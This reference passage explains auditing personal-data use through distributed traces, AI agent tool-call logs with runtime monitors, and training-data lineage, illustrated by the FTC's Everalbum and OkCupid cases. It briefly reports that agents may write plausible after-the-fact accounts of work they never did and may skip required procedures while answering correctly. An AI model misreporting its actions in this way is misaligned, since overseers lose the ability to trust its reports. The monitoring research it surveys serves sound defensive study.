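A distributed trace records one request as it passes through several services. It consists of timed operations called spans. Most companies that collect such traces can use OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that provides a standard format and code libraries. According to OpenTelemetry's *Traces*, each span has a name, a start time, an end time, its own ID and the ID of the trace. Every span except the first, called the root, also has the ID of its parent, the span of the larger operation it belongs to. Developers can add other details as attributes.

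One request to the online shop's support assistant might produce these spans:

| Span | Parent | Service | Operation | Start and end (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | Chat server | Handle request | 0–2,400 |
| B | A | Redaction service | Redact message | 20–60 |
| C | A | Order service | Retrieve order | 70–130 |
| D | C | Order service | Query order database | 80–120 |
| E | A | Language model | Call model | 140–2,300 |

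The trace data has everything an event log needs. The trace ID identifies the case, the operation is the activity, and each span has a time. The end times are also useful because the multi-layer alignment used on the loan log uses the period when each activity was open.

Each service keeps the trace together by passing the trace ID and the parent's ID to the next service in a message header called "traceparent", as OpenTelemetry's *Context propagation* describes. If the redaction service ignores the header, its span ends up in a separate trace, and the assistant appears to have skipped redaction. Developers usually have to change each service's source code to produce traces, which *Anomaly Detection and Root Cause Analysis for Microservice Systems* (2026) calls complex and resource-demanding.

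### Design traces

Anderson and Reza (2026), in *Evaluating Design Conformance Through Trace Comparison*, use distributed traces to check whether a system still follows its design. The designer writes a few "design traces", made of spans that describe what should or should not happen. Each span is either required or disallowed. The designer names its parent and can set a maximum duration. Software then tests every recorded trace:

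1. For each required span, it looks for a recorded span with the same properties that finished within the maximum duration.
2. It checks that the recorded span has the right parent. If the designer allows indirect parents, it searches all the way up to the root.
3. It looks for each disallowed span in the same way, but here a match is a failure.
4. The trace conforms if it contains every required span and no disallowed one.

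The result is a conformance percentage, the share of recorded traces that conform. A trace with one fault lowers it as much as a trace with ten. The software also reports which design span caused each failure, so an engineer can look at the affected request. The software doesn't need to search for an optimal alignment, and it can test many traces in parallel because each test is independent.

Anderson and Reza tried this comparison on a small system they had built. A test program sends requests to a gateway, the gateway calls a single microservice, and the microservice uses a database. The design requires every request to follow that path in less than 500 milliseconds and forbids the gateway from contacting the database directly. They deliberately introduced three deviations, each affecting some of the requests, and sent 100,000 requests, of which 18,912 did not conform to the design.

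| Cause of failure | Spans |
|---|---|
| Required operation missing | 6,985 |
| Operation took too long | 5,982 |
| Disallowed operation present | 7,445 |

The causes add up to 20,412 because some traces failed for more than one reason. The paper reports 79.9% conformance, but its counts give 81.1%. Double counting doesn't explain the difference, because subtracting all 20,412 failures from 100,000 would give 79.6%.

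The experiment shows that the software can recognise the kinds of fault the designer listed in advance. Anderson and Reza report that it identified and categorised the errors correctly, but not how many requests they planted each fault in, so readers can't work out how many faults it missed. The failure rate of 18.9% depends on how often they triggered the faults, so it isn't evidence about real systems. They also wrote the design for a system they were about to build, so the design had no vague or outdated parts.

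A real system's design would be harder to keep accurate. Huye, Shkuro and Sambasivan (2023) found in *Lifting the veil on Meta's microservice architecture* that Meta's teams deploy and retire services every day, and that requests of the same kind often take different paths. They also note that researchers' test systems are much simpler.

### Undocumented calls and the order of steps

None of the three requirements in the experiment concerns personal data, but the shop could write similar ones for its support assistant. It could require a redaction span in every request and forbid the chat server from querying the order database directly.

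Like any list of rules, though, the design traces would let an unlisted transcript export pass. The method ignores recorded spans that the design doesn't mention, because tracing libraries automatically record many technical operations that no designer would list. An auditor could apply a stricter rule only to outgoing calls, most of which OpenTelemetry labels as "client" spans, and require each one to have a documented destination. That rule would catch the export without flagging every internal function.

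The method can also miss steps that happen in the wrong order. In the test system, each service calls the next, so the parent links determine the order. In the support assistant, the chat server calls both the redaction service and the language model, so their spans, B and E, have the same parent. If redaction ran after the call to the language model, both spans would still have the right parent, and the trace would conform because the design has no attribute for order. The recorded times would show the mistake, so the auditor could add a rule that B must end before E starts.

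### Recording data fields and purposes

A request path shows which services took part, but not what personal data they exchanged or why. An earlier system, *Hawk* (Grünewald, Kiesel and colleagues, 2023), collects some of this information for the GDPR. Hawk uses a service mesh, which places a small program called a proxy next to each service and sends the service's traffic through it, so the proxy can record messages without changes to the service. It keeps the names of the data fields and discards their values. For example, the record of a message containing a customer's postcode shows a field called "postcode" but not the postcode itself. Developers and legal experts then mark which fields are personal data and add information such as the purpose.

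Hawk's examples include two counts that bear directly on the documentation:

- transfers outside the EU, which it detects by looking up the location of the IP address
- calls to a payment service that do not state a purpose

A company can use such counts when it releases a new version of a service. The company at first sends only part of the traffic to the new version. If a count crosses a set limit, it can return to the old version before most customers are affected.

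Both counts have gaps. An IP address gives the location of the machine that received the data, but the recipient may send the data on to another country. A call labelled with a false purpose passes the check, as Bob's "treatment" label did in the hospital. Hawk's proxies can't read encrypted messages that they can't intercept, so in those cases developers have to add a library to the service. In preliminary tests, the proxy extension tripled the response time compared with the service mesh's default monitoring, although Grünewald and colleagues had not yet tried to optimise the extension.

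Hawk may be most useful for conformance checking as a second source to compare with the event log. Suppose the proxies count 10,000 calls to an outside company in a day, but the shop's traces contain only 9,000, with nothing deliberately left out. The auditor then knows that at least 1,000 calls are missing from the event log.

Kiesel and Grünewald (2024), in *Extending Business Process Management for Regulatory Transparency*, come closer to a full comparison with the documentation. They built a demonstration microservice system around a shopping checkout. Each event in its log names an activity, the categories of personal data, the purposes and the legal bases, and the OpenTelemetry trace ID serves as the case identifier. The normative model is a process diagram in which somebody has attached the permitted data and purposes to each activity. Software compares the log with the diagram activity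 by activity, using orange to mark processing that appears only in the log and blue for processing that appears only in the diagram.

This is essentially the log that Basin, Debois and Hildebrandt's comparison of policies and processes lacked. If the shop logged the support assistant this way, a home address in the call to the language model would show up in orange unless the diagram allowed it.

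The system doesn't involve AI, and Kiesel and Grünewald don't measure how many violations it finds or misses. Its main weakness is that developers have to write the log entries by hand. A developer who doesn't realise that an export contains personal data won't label it, and neither will one who wants to hide it. Kiesel and Grünewald considered adding the labels to the spans instead, but point out that one span can cover several business activities, so it would be unclear which one a purpose belonged to.

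### Rare flows in a sampled log

Large systems produce more traces than their owners want to store. One of Alibaba's e-commerce systems generates between 18.6 and 20.5 pebibytes of traces a day, or more than 20 million gigabytes, according to *Mint* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2025). OpenTelemetry's libraries keep every trace by default (Uptrace, *OpenTelemetry Sampling*), but operators can keep only a sample. In high-volume systems, a sample of 1% or less can often represent the rest very accurately, according to OpenTelemetry's *Sampling*.

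That may be true of typical response times, but it is not true of rare data flows. Suppose the support assistant handles 100,000 requests and an undeclared flow occurs in 50 of them. If the shop keeps each trace with probability *s*, independently of the others, the chance that it keeps none of *k* affected traces is

P(none recorded) = (1 − *s*)^*k*

With *s* = 0.01 and *k* = 50, this is 0.99^50, or about a 60% chance that the log contains no record of the flow, however good the normative model is.

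| Share of traces kept | Chance of recording none of the 50 |
|---|---|
| 1% | 60% |
| 5% | 8% |
| 10% | 0.5% |

The formula also shows that a clean sample proves little. At a sampling rate of 1%, a flow that affected 298 of the 100,000 requests would still have a 5% chance of not being recorded at all. If the flow continues and affects 50 requests every day, the chance of recording none of them falls to about 5% after six days. Sampling is therefore a bigger problem for one-off misuse, and for complaints about a particular request, which has only a 1% chance of being in the log. At Alibaba, which combined two kinds of sampling, about 27% of analysts' searches for traces failed because the system had not kept the one they needed.

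These calculations assume head sampling, in which the software randomly decides whether to keep a trace when the request begins. With tail sampling, it decides after most or all of the spans have arrived, for example by keeping traces of requests that failed or were slow. A fast, error-free export could then be even less likely to be kept. But the shop could also use tail sampling to keep every trace that contains a call to an undocumented destination. It would have to set this rule before the call happened, because nobody can recover a discarded trace.

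Another solution, Mint, separates each trace into a pattern that many requests share and the details that vary between them. It stores the pattern for every request but the full details only for a sample, which cut storage to an average of 2.7% of the original amount in tests. This would be much better for checking request paths than discarding 99% of the traces, although an auditor might still need a missing detail to identify the data or the recipient.

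*Trace Sampling 2.0* (2025) describes a different method, which drops individual spans that software can infer from the source code and the remaining spans. This makes sense for diagnosing slow requests, but it would weaken an audit, because an inferred redaction span would show only that the code normally redacts at that point, and the auditor wants to know whether it did so this time.

### Lost spans

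Companies also lose spans they meant to keep. Huye (2026), in *Characterizing Microservices and Accommodating Tracing Observability Loss*, found gaps in about 41% of the traces in one Alibaba dataset, 10% in a later one and 6% in an Uber dataset. The causes are unknown, but overloaded tracing software is probably one of them. OpenTelemetry can drop spans without marking the gap.

As with any unrecorded event, a lost redaction span causes a false alarm and a lost export span hides a violation. These losses may not be random. Huye suggests that overloaded services lose the most spans and are also the most likely to be behaving unusually. Someone copying many customer records could cause such an overload.

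Meta's traces can be incomplete by design, because each service may have its own sampling policy and a trace can begin or end partway through a request. For one group of requests, Huye and colleagues found that 80% of the call paths that reached the third level ended early, although most traces in that group didn't go that deep. An auditor who treated every missing span as a skipped step would get many false alarms.

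### What a complete trace leaves out

Even if the shop recorded every span, the span for the order lookup would contain little information about the order. Under OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for database client spans*, a span identifies the database system and usually the table and the operation. It may include the text of the query, such as "find all orders by customer ? since date ?", but by default it omits the values that replace the question marks, because they may be personal data. It also omits the number of rows returned, so the auditor can't see whose orders the assistant looked up or how many it retrieved. The standard fields also don't include the purpose of the lookup.

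The shop could record more, but then its traces would become another collection of personal data. OpenTelemetry's *Handling sensitive data* recommends avoiding personal information unless it is absolutely necessary, and shows how to replace a user's ID with a hash, a code calculated from the ID. If both the chat request and the order lookup carried a hash of the customer's ID, the auditor could test whether the hashes matched without seeing the ID. But short numeric IDs are easy to recover by hashing every possible number, so the shop would still need to protect the traces.

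The call to the language model has similar gaps. Its span may show the time and destination but not the prompt, unless the developers also log prompts and tool calls. If another company runs the model, the shop's trace normally doesn't show what happens inside that company's systems.

Traces also follow requests, but much of what happens to personal data happens later. For example, a nightly job that sends the day's transcripts to another company wouldn't appear in any customer's trace, because no customer's request would start it. Every request that day could still conform perfectly. The promised deletion would also be missing from the request's trace if it happened half an hour after the reply. OpenTelemetry lets developers link later work to the original request, but the links are optional.

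The nightly job may have a trace of its own, but an auditor can easily overlook it. Anderson and Reza's method starts by selecting the traces that the design is meant to cover, and an analyst who selects customer requests will leave out the job. The trace might also be missing from the log. A job that runs once a night produces 30 traces a month, and at a sampling rate of 1% there is a 74% chance that the shop keeps none of them, even if the job copies every transcript. Scheduled jobs are few enough that the shop could trace all of them. An auditor should ask for a list of these jobs before looking at any customer's request.

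## AI agents: checking recorded tool calls against required procedures

The services in the design-trace experiment could make only the calls their developers had written. In an AI agent, a language model chooses which tools to use, in what sequence and with what data. These tools are functions that, for example, look up an order or send an email. *Runtime Compliance Verification for AI Agents* (Kahani, Barati and Addae, 2026) points out that the same agent can comply with the GDPR in one conversation and break it in the next, with no change to its code, instructions or model. An auditor therefore learns less from an agent's source code than from an ordinary program's, and depends more on the record of each run.

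### What an agent run leaves behind

If the online shop rebuilt its support assistant as an agent, one request about a late parcel could leave these records:

| Record | Contents |
|---|---|
| Messages | The customer's complaint and the agent's reply |
| Model calls | The agent's instructions, the conversation so far and the model's output |
| Tool calls | "Look up order", with the order number as its argument |
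| Tool results | The customer's name, address, items and delivery status |

*Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 90 studies published between 2024 and August 2026. It found that logging methods commonly keep the inputs, results, timing and context of each step, but fewer record the agent's reasoning or permissions. They also record a single agent's actions more consistently than exchanges between agents. The survey covers research, so companies' own logs may be better or worse.

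Without the permissions, an auditor who sees in the log that the agent opened a customer's payment details can't tell whether the agent got around a restriction or the shop had given it access to everything. Getting around a restriction would be a security failure, whereas full access would be the shop's decision and should be described in its documentation.

An agent also describes its own work, in its reasoning or in a closing summary. This description is weaker evidence than a tool call that the surrounding software logged when it ran the tool, because a language model can write that it checked the delivery address whether or not it did. *Trace Integrity for LLM Data Agents* (2026) warns that a model that has already seen the data can fill in a vague plan afterwards and give a plausible account of a calculation it never committed to. The paper recommends making the agent specify its calculation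 before it sees any values, and keeping a structured record that someone else can rerun. Its experiment did not test the first recommendation separately.

Some tools also reconstruct reasoning that an agent never wrote down. Wang and colleagues describe one, Watson, which infers the reasoning from the agent's inputs and outputs. An auditor should treat such a reconstruction as a hypothesis. Even reasoning that the agent did write down, such as "I opened the record to answer the customer", is only a claim about purpose, like the treatment label the cardiologist chose in the hospital.

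Most of the logging methods in the survey work from inside the agent's software, which gives them a lot of context, but they may miss things that happen elsewhere. If the agent can run code, one tool call labelled "run script" could send the whole customer database to another company. AgentSight, another system in the survey, monitors the agent from outside, through the operating system and the encrypted connections. It could detect the transfer, but someone would have to work out which request had caused it. Few methods combine the two approaches.

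An outside auditor may have no log. *Mining Workflow Graphs for Black-Box Boundary Testing of Conversational LLM Agents* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes building one by chatting with the agent. A language model gave each turn an activity label, such as "request confirmation", and software joined the labels into a graph of the agent's workflow. The graph helps testers find out whether the agent skips a confirmation, but it contains only what appears in the agent's replies, so it would not show an export of the transcript.

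### From tool calls to formulas

Elkoussy and Perez (2026), in *AgentLTL*, adapt conformance checking to agents' tool calls. Their software turns each call into an event with four parts:

*c* = (tool name, arguments, result, position in the run)

The rules use temporal logic, as in the check of the Dreyer Foundation's log, but they refer to the order of events instead of clock time. For example, the formula

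G(search → F cite)

means that every search must eventually lead to a citation. G stands for "at every point from here on" and F for "at some point from here on".

Their opening example is an agent that answers questions about a code repository. In run A, it searches the repository, reads a file, searches for a piece of text and answers. In run B, it gives the same answer without using any tool. A test that looks only at the answer accepts both. The procedure contains three rules:

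| Rule | Run A | Run B |
|---|---|---|
| A search comes before the answer | Satisfied | Violated |
| The agent reads a file | Satisfied | Violated |
| Everything the answer names appears in a tool result | Satisfied | Violated |

The third rule, which Elkoussy and Perez call grounding, has the formula

∀*e* ∈ ent(*a*): *e* ∈ out(*τ*)

Here ent(*a*) is the set of names, file paths and numbers in the answer *a*, and out(*τ*) is the set of names, file paths and numbers that tools returned during the run *τ*. Suppose the answer is that the function "parse_config" is in the file "loader.py", so ent(*a*) contains "parse_config" and "loader.py". In run A, the tool results contain both, so the formula is true. In run B, out(*τ*) is empty, so the formula is false.

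But Run B would satisfy the citation formula because it contains no search. Like the grant-making rules, the formula is satisfied if its trigger never appears, so the procedure needs a separate rule requiring the search.

The ready-made ordering rule Before(*x*, *y*) can miss violations because it compares only the first use of each tool. If the shop required its agent to verify a customer's identity before looking up an order, the agent could verify one customer and then open the orders of 20 others without violating Before(verify identity, look up order). A stricter rule would require a verification with the customer's number for every customer whose order the agent opened. AgentLTL can express this rule because its events include the arguments, but the hospital algorithm could not, since it ignored whose record the doctor had opened.

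Software combines the results into a score:

score = 1 − (weight of the violated rules) / (weight of all rules)

The benchmark gives a weight of 4 to a rule about the full sequence of steps, 3 to a rule about the number of calls, and 1 to a rule about a call's exact arguments. For a procedure with one rule of each kind, an agent that performed the right steps on the wrong customer's order would score 1 − 1/8 ≈ 0.88. An agent that worked on the correct customer's order but took the steps in the wrong sequence would score 0.5. These weights suit a test of whether agents can follow instructions, but a data audit would need nearly the opposite weighting.

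### Correct answers from incorrect procedures

Elkoussy and Perez tested seven models on 12 kinds of procedure at five levels of difficulty, with 360 runs per model in each setting. The tools did simple arithmetic and had names like "tool_a", so the models could not guess the procedure from them. These are the results for three of the models without any enforcement:

| Model | Correct answers | Average score | Sequence rules satisfied |
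|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | 99% | 0.91 | 62% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 94% | 0.74 | 15% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 43% | 0.87 | 69% |

DeepSeek-V4-Pro nearly always found the right answer but rarely followed the prescribed sequence. Some of these violations may be harmless, since models sometimes make several calls at once to save time. But the table shows that an auditor can't infer compliance from correct answers.

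The same rules can block a tool call before it runs. In one setting, the software blocked each call that broke a rule and warned the agent, but let the call through if the agent immediately repeated it unchanged. This setting raised the average score of five of the seven models. The agents rarely repeated a blocked call, but the exception would be unacceptable for a rule against exporting customer data. Under a stricter setting, which ended a run after repeated violations, three models scored lower than they had unaided.

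Elkoussy and Perez also tested the grounding rule on 160 questions about 16 real code repositories. With the default instructions, Qwen3.5-397B answered about half correctly, but none of its correct answers passed the rule. When the researchers told the models to answer only from retrieved evidence, more runs passed, mostly because the models refused to answer, and a refusal passes automatically because it names nothing.

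Customer service is closer to the shop's situation. *CXBENCH* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 120 tasks in areas such as banking, insurance and healthcare. In one task, a customer reports an unauthorised payment, and a US banking rule requires the agent to explain that the bank needs written confirmation and where to send it. Two agents can file identical disputes even though only one gave this explanation. The software that runs the tools writes the log and can only add to it, so the check doesn't depend on the agent's own account.

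Of 840 agent runs, 69% achieved the right result, but only 14% also followed the required process. In banking, 94% achieved the right result and 6% also followed the process. Fixed rules checked the order of events and the use of tools, while a language model judged whether the agent had said what it was required to say. Of the 466 runs with a correct result and a faulty process, 329 were marked faulty only by the language model.

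That judge made mistakes on some of the 120 runs that an expert reviewed. The published rates imply that it passed 33 runs, 10 of which the expert considered violations. It failed the other 87, and the expert disagreed about four of them. The researchers had used these runs to improve the judge, so it may do worse on new ones.

The result also depends heavily on which rules are checked. Normally, the surrounding software submitted each case once the customer had confirmed it. When GPT-5.4 could submit cases itself, the share of runs that passed both tests fell from 21% to 0.8%. After Yu and colleagues removed the checks on how cases were submitted, the share was 18%. The records and customers were artificial, so these figures don't estimate how often real customer-service agents break the rules.

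### Procedures without one correct order

An agent may reasonably check the delivery status before the order details, or afterwards, or skip it because the customer has already supplied it. A Petri net with a single sequence would flag most of these runs. Singh, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *ContractEval*, avoid this by requiring only a partial order, which fixes the order of two steps only where one depends on the other. They also start from instructions in ordinary language, whereas Elkoussy and Perez generated their formulas from model solutions. The method has four steps:

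1. Translate the instructions into a graph of duties, with arrows for the dependencies between them.
2. Keep only the duties that apply to the current request. For a refund, the agent must check eligibility before approving it, but the rules for exchanges drop out.
3. Extract a second graph from the agent's answer or log, and discard any step without supporting text.
4. Match the two graphs. An unmatched duty is an omission, and an unmatched action is an extra step.

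Omissions correspond to model moves in an alignment, and extra steps correspond to log moves. Duties that apply throughout, such as protecting privacy, don't fit into a graph of steps, so the method checks them separately.

To test ContractEval, Singh and colleagues took 200 correct runs under 10 sets of instructions and made six faulty versions of each, for a total of 1,400 cases. Language models that saw only the final answer detected an average of 50% of the faulty cases. Those that also saw the log detected 57%, and the best of them still missed 29%. ContractEval found every fault when people had checked both graphs, but this result is less impressive because the researchers had derived the second graph from the correct runs and the faults they had planted. When a language model extracted that graph, ContractEval kept much of its advantage, but its results depended on how well the extraction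 worked.

Translating the instructions can also introduce errors. *MANTRA* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to translate a manual twice, once into checks on the log and once into a model of which steps are possible in which situation. A solver, a program that searches for combinations satisfying a set of formulas, then looks for runs that one translation allows and the other forbids. Each disagreement indicates a likely error, which the software tries to repair before referring it to a person. This method produced 285 test tasks in six fields, some from manuals of more than 50 pages. An auditor could check the translation of a privacy policy the same way, but would miss any misreading that both translations share.

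Extra steps are still hard to judge, because an unlisted tool call may be part of a sensible new way to help a customer. As with microservices, the shop could apply the strict rule only to outgoing data, letting the agent use any internal tool but send data only to documented recipients.

### Checking purposes on agent logs

An agent can follow every step of a procedure and still use data for the wrong purpose. For example, it might verify the customer, look up the order, answer the question and then add the customer to a list for an advertising campaign. Elkoussy and Perez say their current rules don't cover privacy. Two other studies check agents' records against declared purposes, though both simplify what a purpose is.

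Kahani and colleagues built a monitor called C-Trace. It labels each event with the kinds of personal data it contains and the purposes it serves. One of their test agents works for a shop, and its policy declares three purposes: support, sales and marketing. The rule for purpose limitation is

∀*i*, ∀*π* ∈ Π(*eᵢ*): *π* ∈ Π

where Π(*eᵢ*) is the set of purposes of event *eᵢ* and Π is the set of declared purposes. If a customer's message leads the agent to send data to an analytics service, the event has the purpose "analytics", which the policy doesn't declare, and the monitor blocks it. A second rule allows only the data that a purpose needs. Support needs an email address and an order number, so a lookup that also includes a date of birth violates the rule.

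The purpose labels come mainly from a hand-written table that gives each tool a purpose. The monitor adds any other purpose that the customer's request names. "Look up customer" always counts as support. If the agent looked up 500 customers to choose recipients for a campaign, and no request had mentioned marketing, the log would contain 500 lookups labeled as support. C-Trace would still block the marketing emails to anyone who had not consented. But the table is least reliable when someone uses a tool for something other than its usual purpose, which is when an auditor most needs accurate labels.

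The researchers tested C-Trace on four agents, using 400 conversations per agent that tried to provoke violations. The agents ran on an older model, GPT-4o mini, in a setup that never refused requests. Without the monitor, attempts to get data used for an undeclared purpose succeeded in 8% to 100% of conversations, depending on the agent and the set of prompts. With the monitor and perfect data labels, none succeeded. Kahani and colleagues say this tests the logic of the rules and does not guarantee anything about a deployed system.

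*Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents* (2026) describes a related mechanism that derives a short-lived certificate from each request and lets the agent use only the tools that the request justifies. This could have stopped the campaign lookups if the current request had nothing to do with marketing. But according to the paper, a certificate does not prove that later uses of the returned data fit the purpose.

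Zheng, Chen and Hu (2025), in *AudAgent*, come closest to the comparison this reference is about, because they start from a company's published privacy policy. Four language models each translate the policy into a list of data types with the conditions for collecting, using, sharing and keeping them. The software keeps the entries that enough of the models agree on. If *M* models judge independently and each is right with probability *α*, an entry with *m* votes is correct with probability

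P = 1 / (1 + ((1 − *α*)/*α*)^(2*m* − *M*))

With four models, three votes and *α* = 0.8, this gives 0.94. The models probably share some training data and therefore some mistakes, so the true figure is likely lower. On Anthropic's policy, one of the four missed three types of data that the others found.

While the agent runs, the software reads its traffic with the language model and outside tools, labels the personal data in it and compares each use with the policy. Two of the labels, including the one for purpose, are much weaker than the policy's terms. Zheng and colleagues found phrases like "to provide and improve our services" too vague to check, so they replaced the purpose with the label "relevant" or "irrelevant". Data count as relevant if they appear again later in the task, for example in a tool call. Sending a customer's address to an advertising company would therefore make the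 address relevant, and only the separate check on recipients could catch the transfer.

The storage-time label has a similar problem, because it measures only the time between the data's first and latest appearances in the run. If the agent saves an address to a file three seconds after receiving it and the address never appears again, the measured storage time is three seconds, even if the file lasts for years.

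In the main demonstration, an agent running on Anthropic's Claude searched the web for a man called Bob and included his personal email address in the search. Anthropic's own policy allowed the collection and use of Bob's data, but the software flagged the search because the researchers had added a user's rule against sharing such addresses. The study shows every step from document to alarm, but it is not an audit of a system in public use because Zheng and colleagues built the agent themselves.

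Another approach follows the data instead of the tools. *AgentPrivArena* (2026) describes a monitor that lists the personal information in everything the agent's tools return. Before the agent sends anything out, the monitor compares the message with this list and decides whether to let it pass, make it less specific or block it. The monitor would detect the agent in the campaign example trying to send the customer list, whatever the lookup tool is normally used for, but it would not detect a transfer that bypassed the agent.

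### Personal data in free text

All three monitors have to recognise personal data in ordinary sentences. A database field called "postcode" is easy to label, but a customer may write the postcode in the middle of a complaint, misspell it or describe the house instead. Zheng and colleagues use Presidio, an open-source program from Microsoft that combines fixed patterns with language analysis and gives each finding a confidence score. Raising the minimum score reduces false alarms but misses more personal data.

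Kahani and colleagues simulated such errors by randomly removing data labels from the events that C-Trace saw. These are the highest shares of violations that it then missed for any of the four agents:

| Labels removed | Consent | Unnecessary data | Disclosure after an erasure request | Undeclared purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 3% | 12% | 0% |
| 25% | 28% | 24% | 33% | 0% |
| 50% | 53% | 45% | 60% | 0% |

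The last column looks reassuring only because the researchers left the purpose labels intact. They did not test what happens when those are wrong.

In a separate test with false data labels added at a rate of 10%, C-Trace raised alarms in up to 16% of harmless conversations. At 16%, an agent with 10,000 harmless conversations a day would trigger 1,600 false alarms, far more than a small privacy team could read.

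Real errors may also be less evenly spread than simulated ones. If a detector has an independent 10% chance of missing each mention of an address, it will miss three out of three mentions only once in 1,000 cases. But a detector that can't recognize the Irish postcode format will miss all three every time. An auditor should therefore measure the error rate on the company's own conversations, and separately for each kind of data.

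Some personal information has no recognisable format. "The woman who broke her hip outside your Leeds shop" contains no name or number, but it reveals health information about someone the shop's staff would recognise. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) states that its checks of tool calls cannot handle rules about the meaning of free text. A language model could judge such sentences, but with the kind of errors that CXBench's judge made.

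### The log as a store of personal data

The auditor can check what the agent did with an address only if the log contains the address or at least a label for it. A log of complete prompts, arguments and results would duplicate much of the shop's customer data and include anything else customers wrote.

C-Trace keeps one record of the events it allowed and another of everything it observed, including the calls it blocked. If the agent tries to pass on a date of birth that support doesn't need, the monitor blocks the call but still records it in the audit log. Erasure is harder to handle, because the rule that the agent must not mention a customer after an erasure request works by looking for that customer's identifier. The monitor therefore has to keep the identifier of someone whose data is supposed to be erased. The rule also covers only later disclosures and does not show that the shop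 deleted anything.

The shop could store only a hash of the identifier, made with a secret key so that outsiders can't recover the identifier by trying every possible value. The monitor would still match an identical email address, but not a mistyped one or a description of the customer.

Another option is to keep the labels and delete the text, as Hawk kept the names of data fields and discarded their values. A label such as "Look up order: name, address; purpose: support" is enough to check most of the rules in this section. But if the detector missed a medical detail, the label is wrong, and nobody can run a better detector once the text is deleted. The shop could keep the full text for a few weeks, have someone check a random sample of labels against it, and then keep only the labels and the measured error rate. If a complaint arrived six months later, the auditor would know how often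 the labels are wrong in general but could not check the ones for that conversation.

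## Training data: photos, lineage records and what can be reconstructed later

Photos, orders and messages that a product collects can become training data months or years later, and the log of the original request won't show that later use. US regulators have documented two such cases, both involving photos.

### Everalbum and face recognition

Everalbum ran Ever, an online photo storage app that about 12 million people installed. In January 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which acts against companies that deceive consumers, announced a complaint against the company and a proposed settlement.

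The company had said in its privacy policy that face recognition helped users organise and share their files, and had added in a single line that files might be used to "help improve and train our products and these technologies". A help page posted in July 2018 implied that Ever used face recognition only if the user had turned it on. Support staff told users that deactivating an account would permanently delete its photos.

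The FTC's *In the Matter of Everalbum, Inc* lists four datasets that the company built from users' faces, mixed with public images, to develop its own face recognition:

| Dataset | Users left out by region or choice | What became of the technology |
|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2017 | None mentioned | Discarded after testing |
| April 2018 | US and EU residents | Discarded after testing |
| June 2018 | Residents of Illinois, Texas, Washington and the EU | Sent to a US government institute for accuracy tests |
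| August 2019 | Anyone who had not turned on face recognition | Used in Ever and in products for other businesses |

Scripts selected the images, skipping blurry faces, duplicates and deactivated accounts. For three of the four datasets, they also skipped faces that software classified as under 13.

Journalists made the practice widely known. Solon and Farivar (2019), in *Ever, the photo storage app, has a side business*, reported for NBC News that Ever trained face recognition on customers' photos and offered it to companies, police and the military. Most of the seven users they interviewed hadn't known. A week after NBC first contacted Ever, the company added a sentence about face recognition for business customers to its policy.

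The settlement, which the FTC finalized in May 2021, required Everalbum to delete the photos of deactivated users and the models it had developed with users' photos. However, one of the two charges concerned the help page's claim that users controlled face recognition and the other concerned the undeleted photos, so neither was about training.

A conformance check would have had the same difficulty with the training. The privacy policy, read literally, allows any training that improves "our products", so all four datasets would have passed. The help page is stricter, but the company built three of the datasets before posting it and the fourth after giving all users a choice. An auditor who applied the help page to all four would be judging most of the training by a document that didn't exist at the time, so every rule in the normative model needs a date.

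The failure to delete photos would have been easy to find. About 36,000 users had deactivated their accounts by the time of the complaint, and until at least October 2019 Everalbum did not delete any deactivated user's photos. A log with two kinds of event, "deactivate account" and "delete photos", would have shown a model move for every deactivation. The policy set no deadline for deletion, but Everalbum went more than two years without deleting any of these photos, so an audit could have assumed almost any deadline and still found the failure.

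To judge the training, an auditor would have needed a log that linked each dataset to the users in it, their settings at the time and the products that used the resulting model. Such a log could also have shown whether the system learned from billions of images every time users grouped their photos, as Solon and Farivar described, or from four separate datasets containing millions of faces, as the FTC described.

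### OkCupid's photos at another company

The FTC's more recent case concerns the dating site OkCupid. According to the FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief*, the head of the AI company Clarifai emailed one of OkCupid's founders in September 2014 to ask for photos. The founders had invested in Clarifai. OkCupid gave it access to nearly three million photos, with location and demographic data, without signing an agreement on how Clarifai could use them. OkCupid's policy allowed sharing with service providers, business partners and affiliated companies, and the FTC says Clarifai was none of these.

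The complaint doesn't mention training, but The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos* reports that Clarifai confirmed in April 2026 that it had deleted the photos and the models trained on them. A New York Times article had prompted the FTC's investigation in 2019. OkCupid denied its involvement for years, and the FTC had to go to court to make it hand over information. The March 2026 settlement forbids OkCupid from misrepresenting its data practices but includes no fine.

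A log of outgoing transfers that named each recipient would have shown this violation at once, because Clarifai was not on the list of permitted recipients. But OkCupid's president and chief technology officer arranged the transfer, and executives can often get data out without using the software that writes the log. OkCupid's log would also have ended at the transfer, so only Clarifai's records could have shown the training.

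More than 11 years passed between the transfer and the settlement. A company that kept its logs for only the six-month minimum the AI Act requires would have deleted the evidence before anyone outside the company asked about it.

### Why training doesn't fit an ordinary event log

In an ordinary event log, each event belongs to one case. Suppose the online shop trains its recommendation model every month on the orders of 50,000 customers. If the analyst treats each customer as a case, every training run is copied into 50,000 traces. After a year, the log contains 600,000 training events, although the shop trained the model only 12 times. If the analyst treats each training run as a case instead, the log stays small, but a customer's deletion request doesn't belong to any run. The analyst then can't see whether the shop kept training on that customer's orders after the request.

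Object-centric event logs remove the need to choose. Each event can refer to any number of objects of different types, such as customers, datasets and models, and the log can also record relations between objects. Process miners have a common format for such logs, called OCEL. The shop's log might look like this:

| Date | Activity | Objects |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March | Build dataset | Order table, dataset D1, 50,000 customers |
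| 2 March | Train | Dataset D1, model M1 |
| 20 March | Delete account | Customer 713 |
| 1 April | Train | Dataset D1, model M1 (starting point), model M2 (result) |
| 3 April | Deploy | Model M2, advertising service |

If the shop promises to stop using people's data once they delete their accounts, the rule for customer *u*, dataset *d* and time *t* is

train(*d*, *t*) and *u* ∈ *d* IMPLIES no delete-account(*u*, *t*′) with *t*′ < *t*

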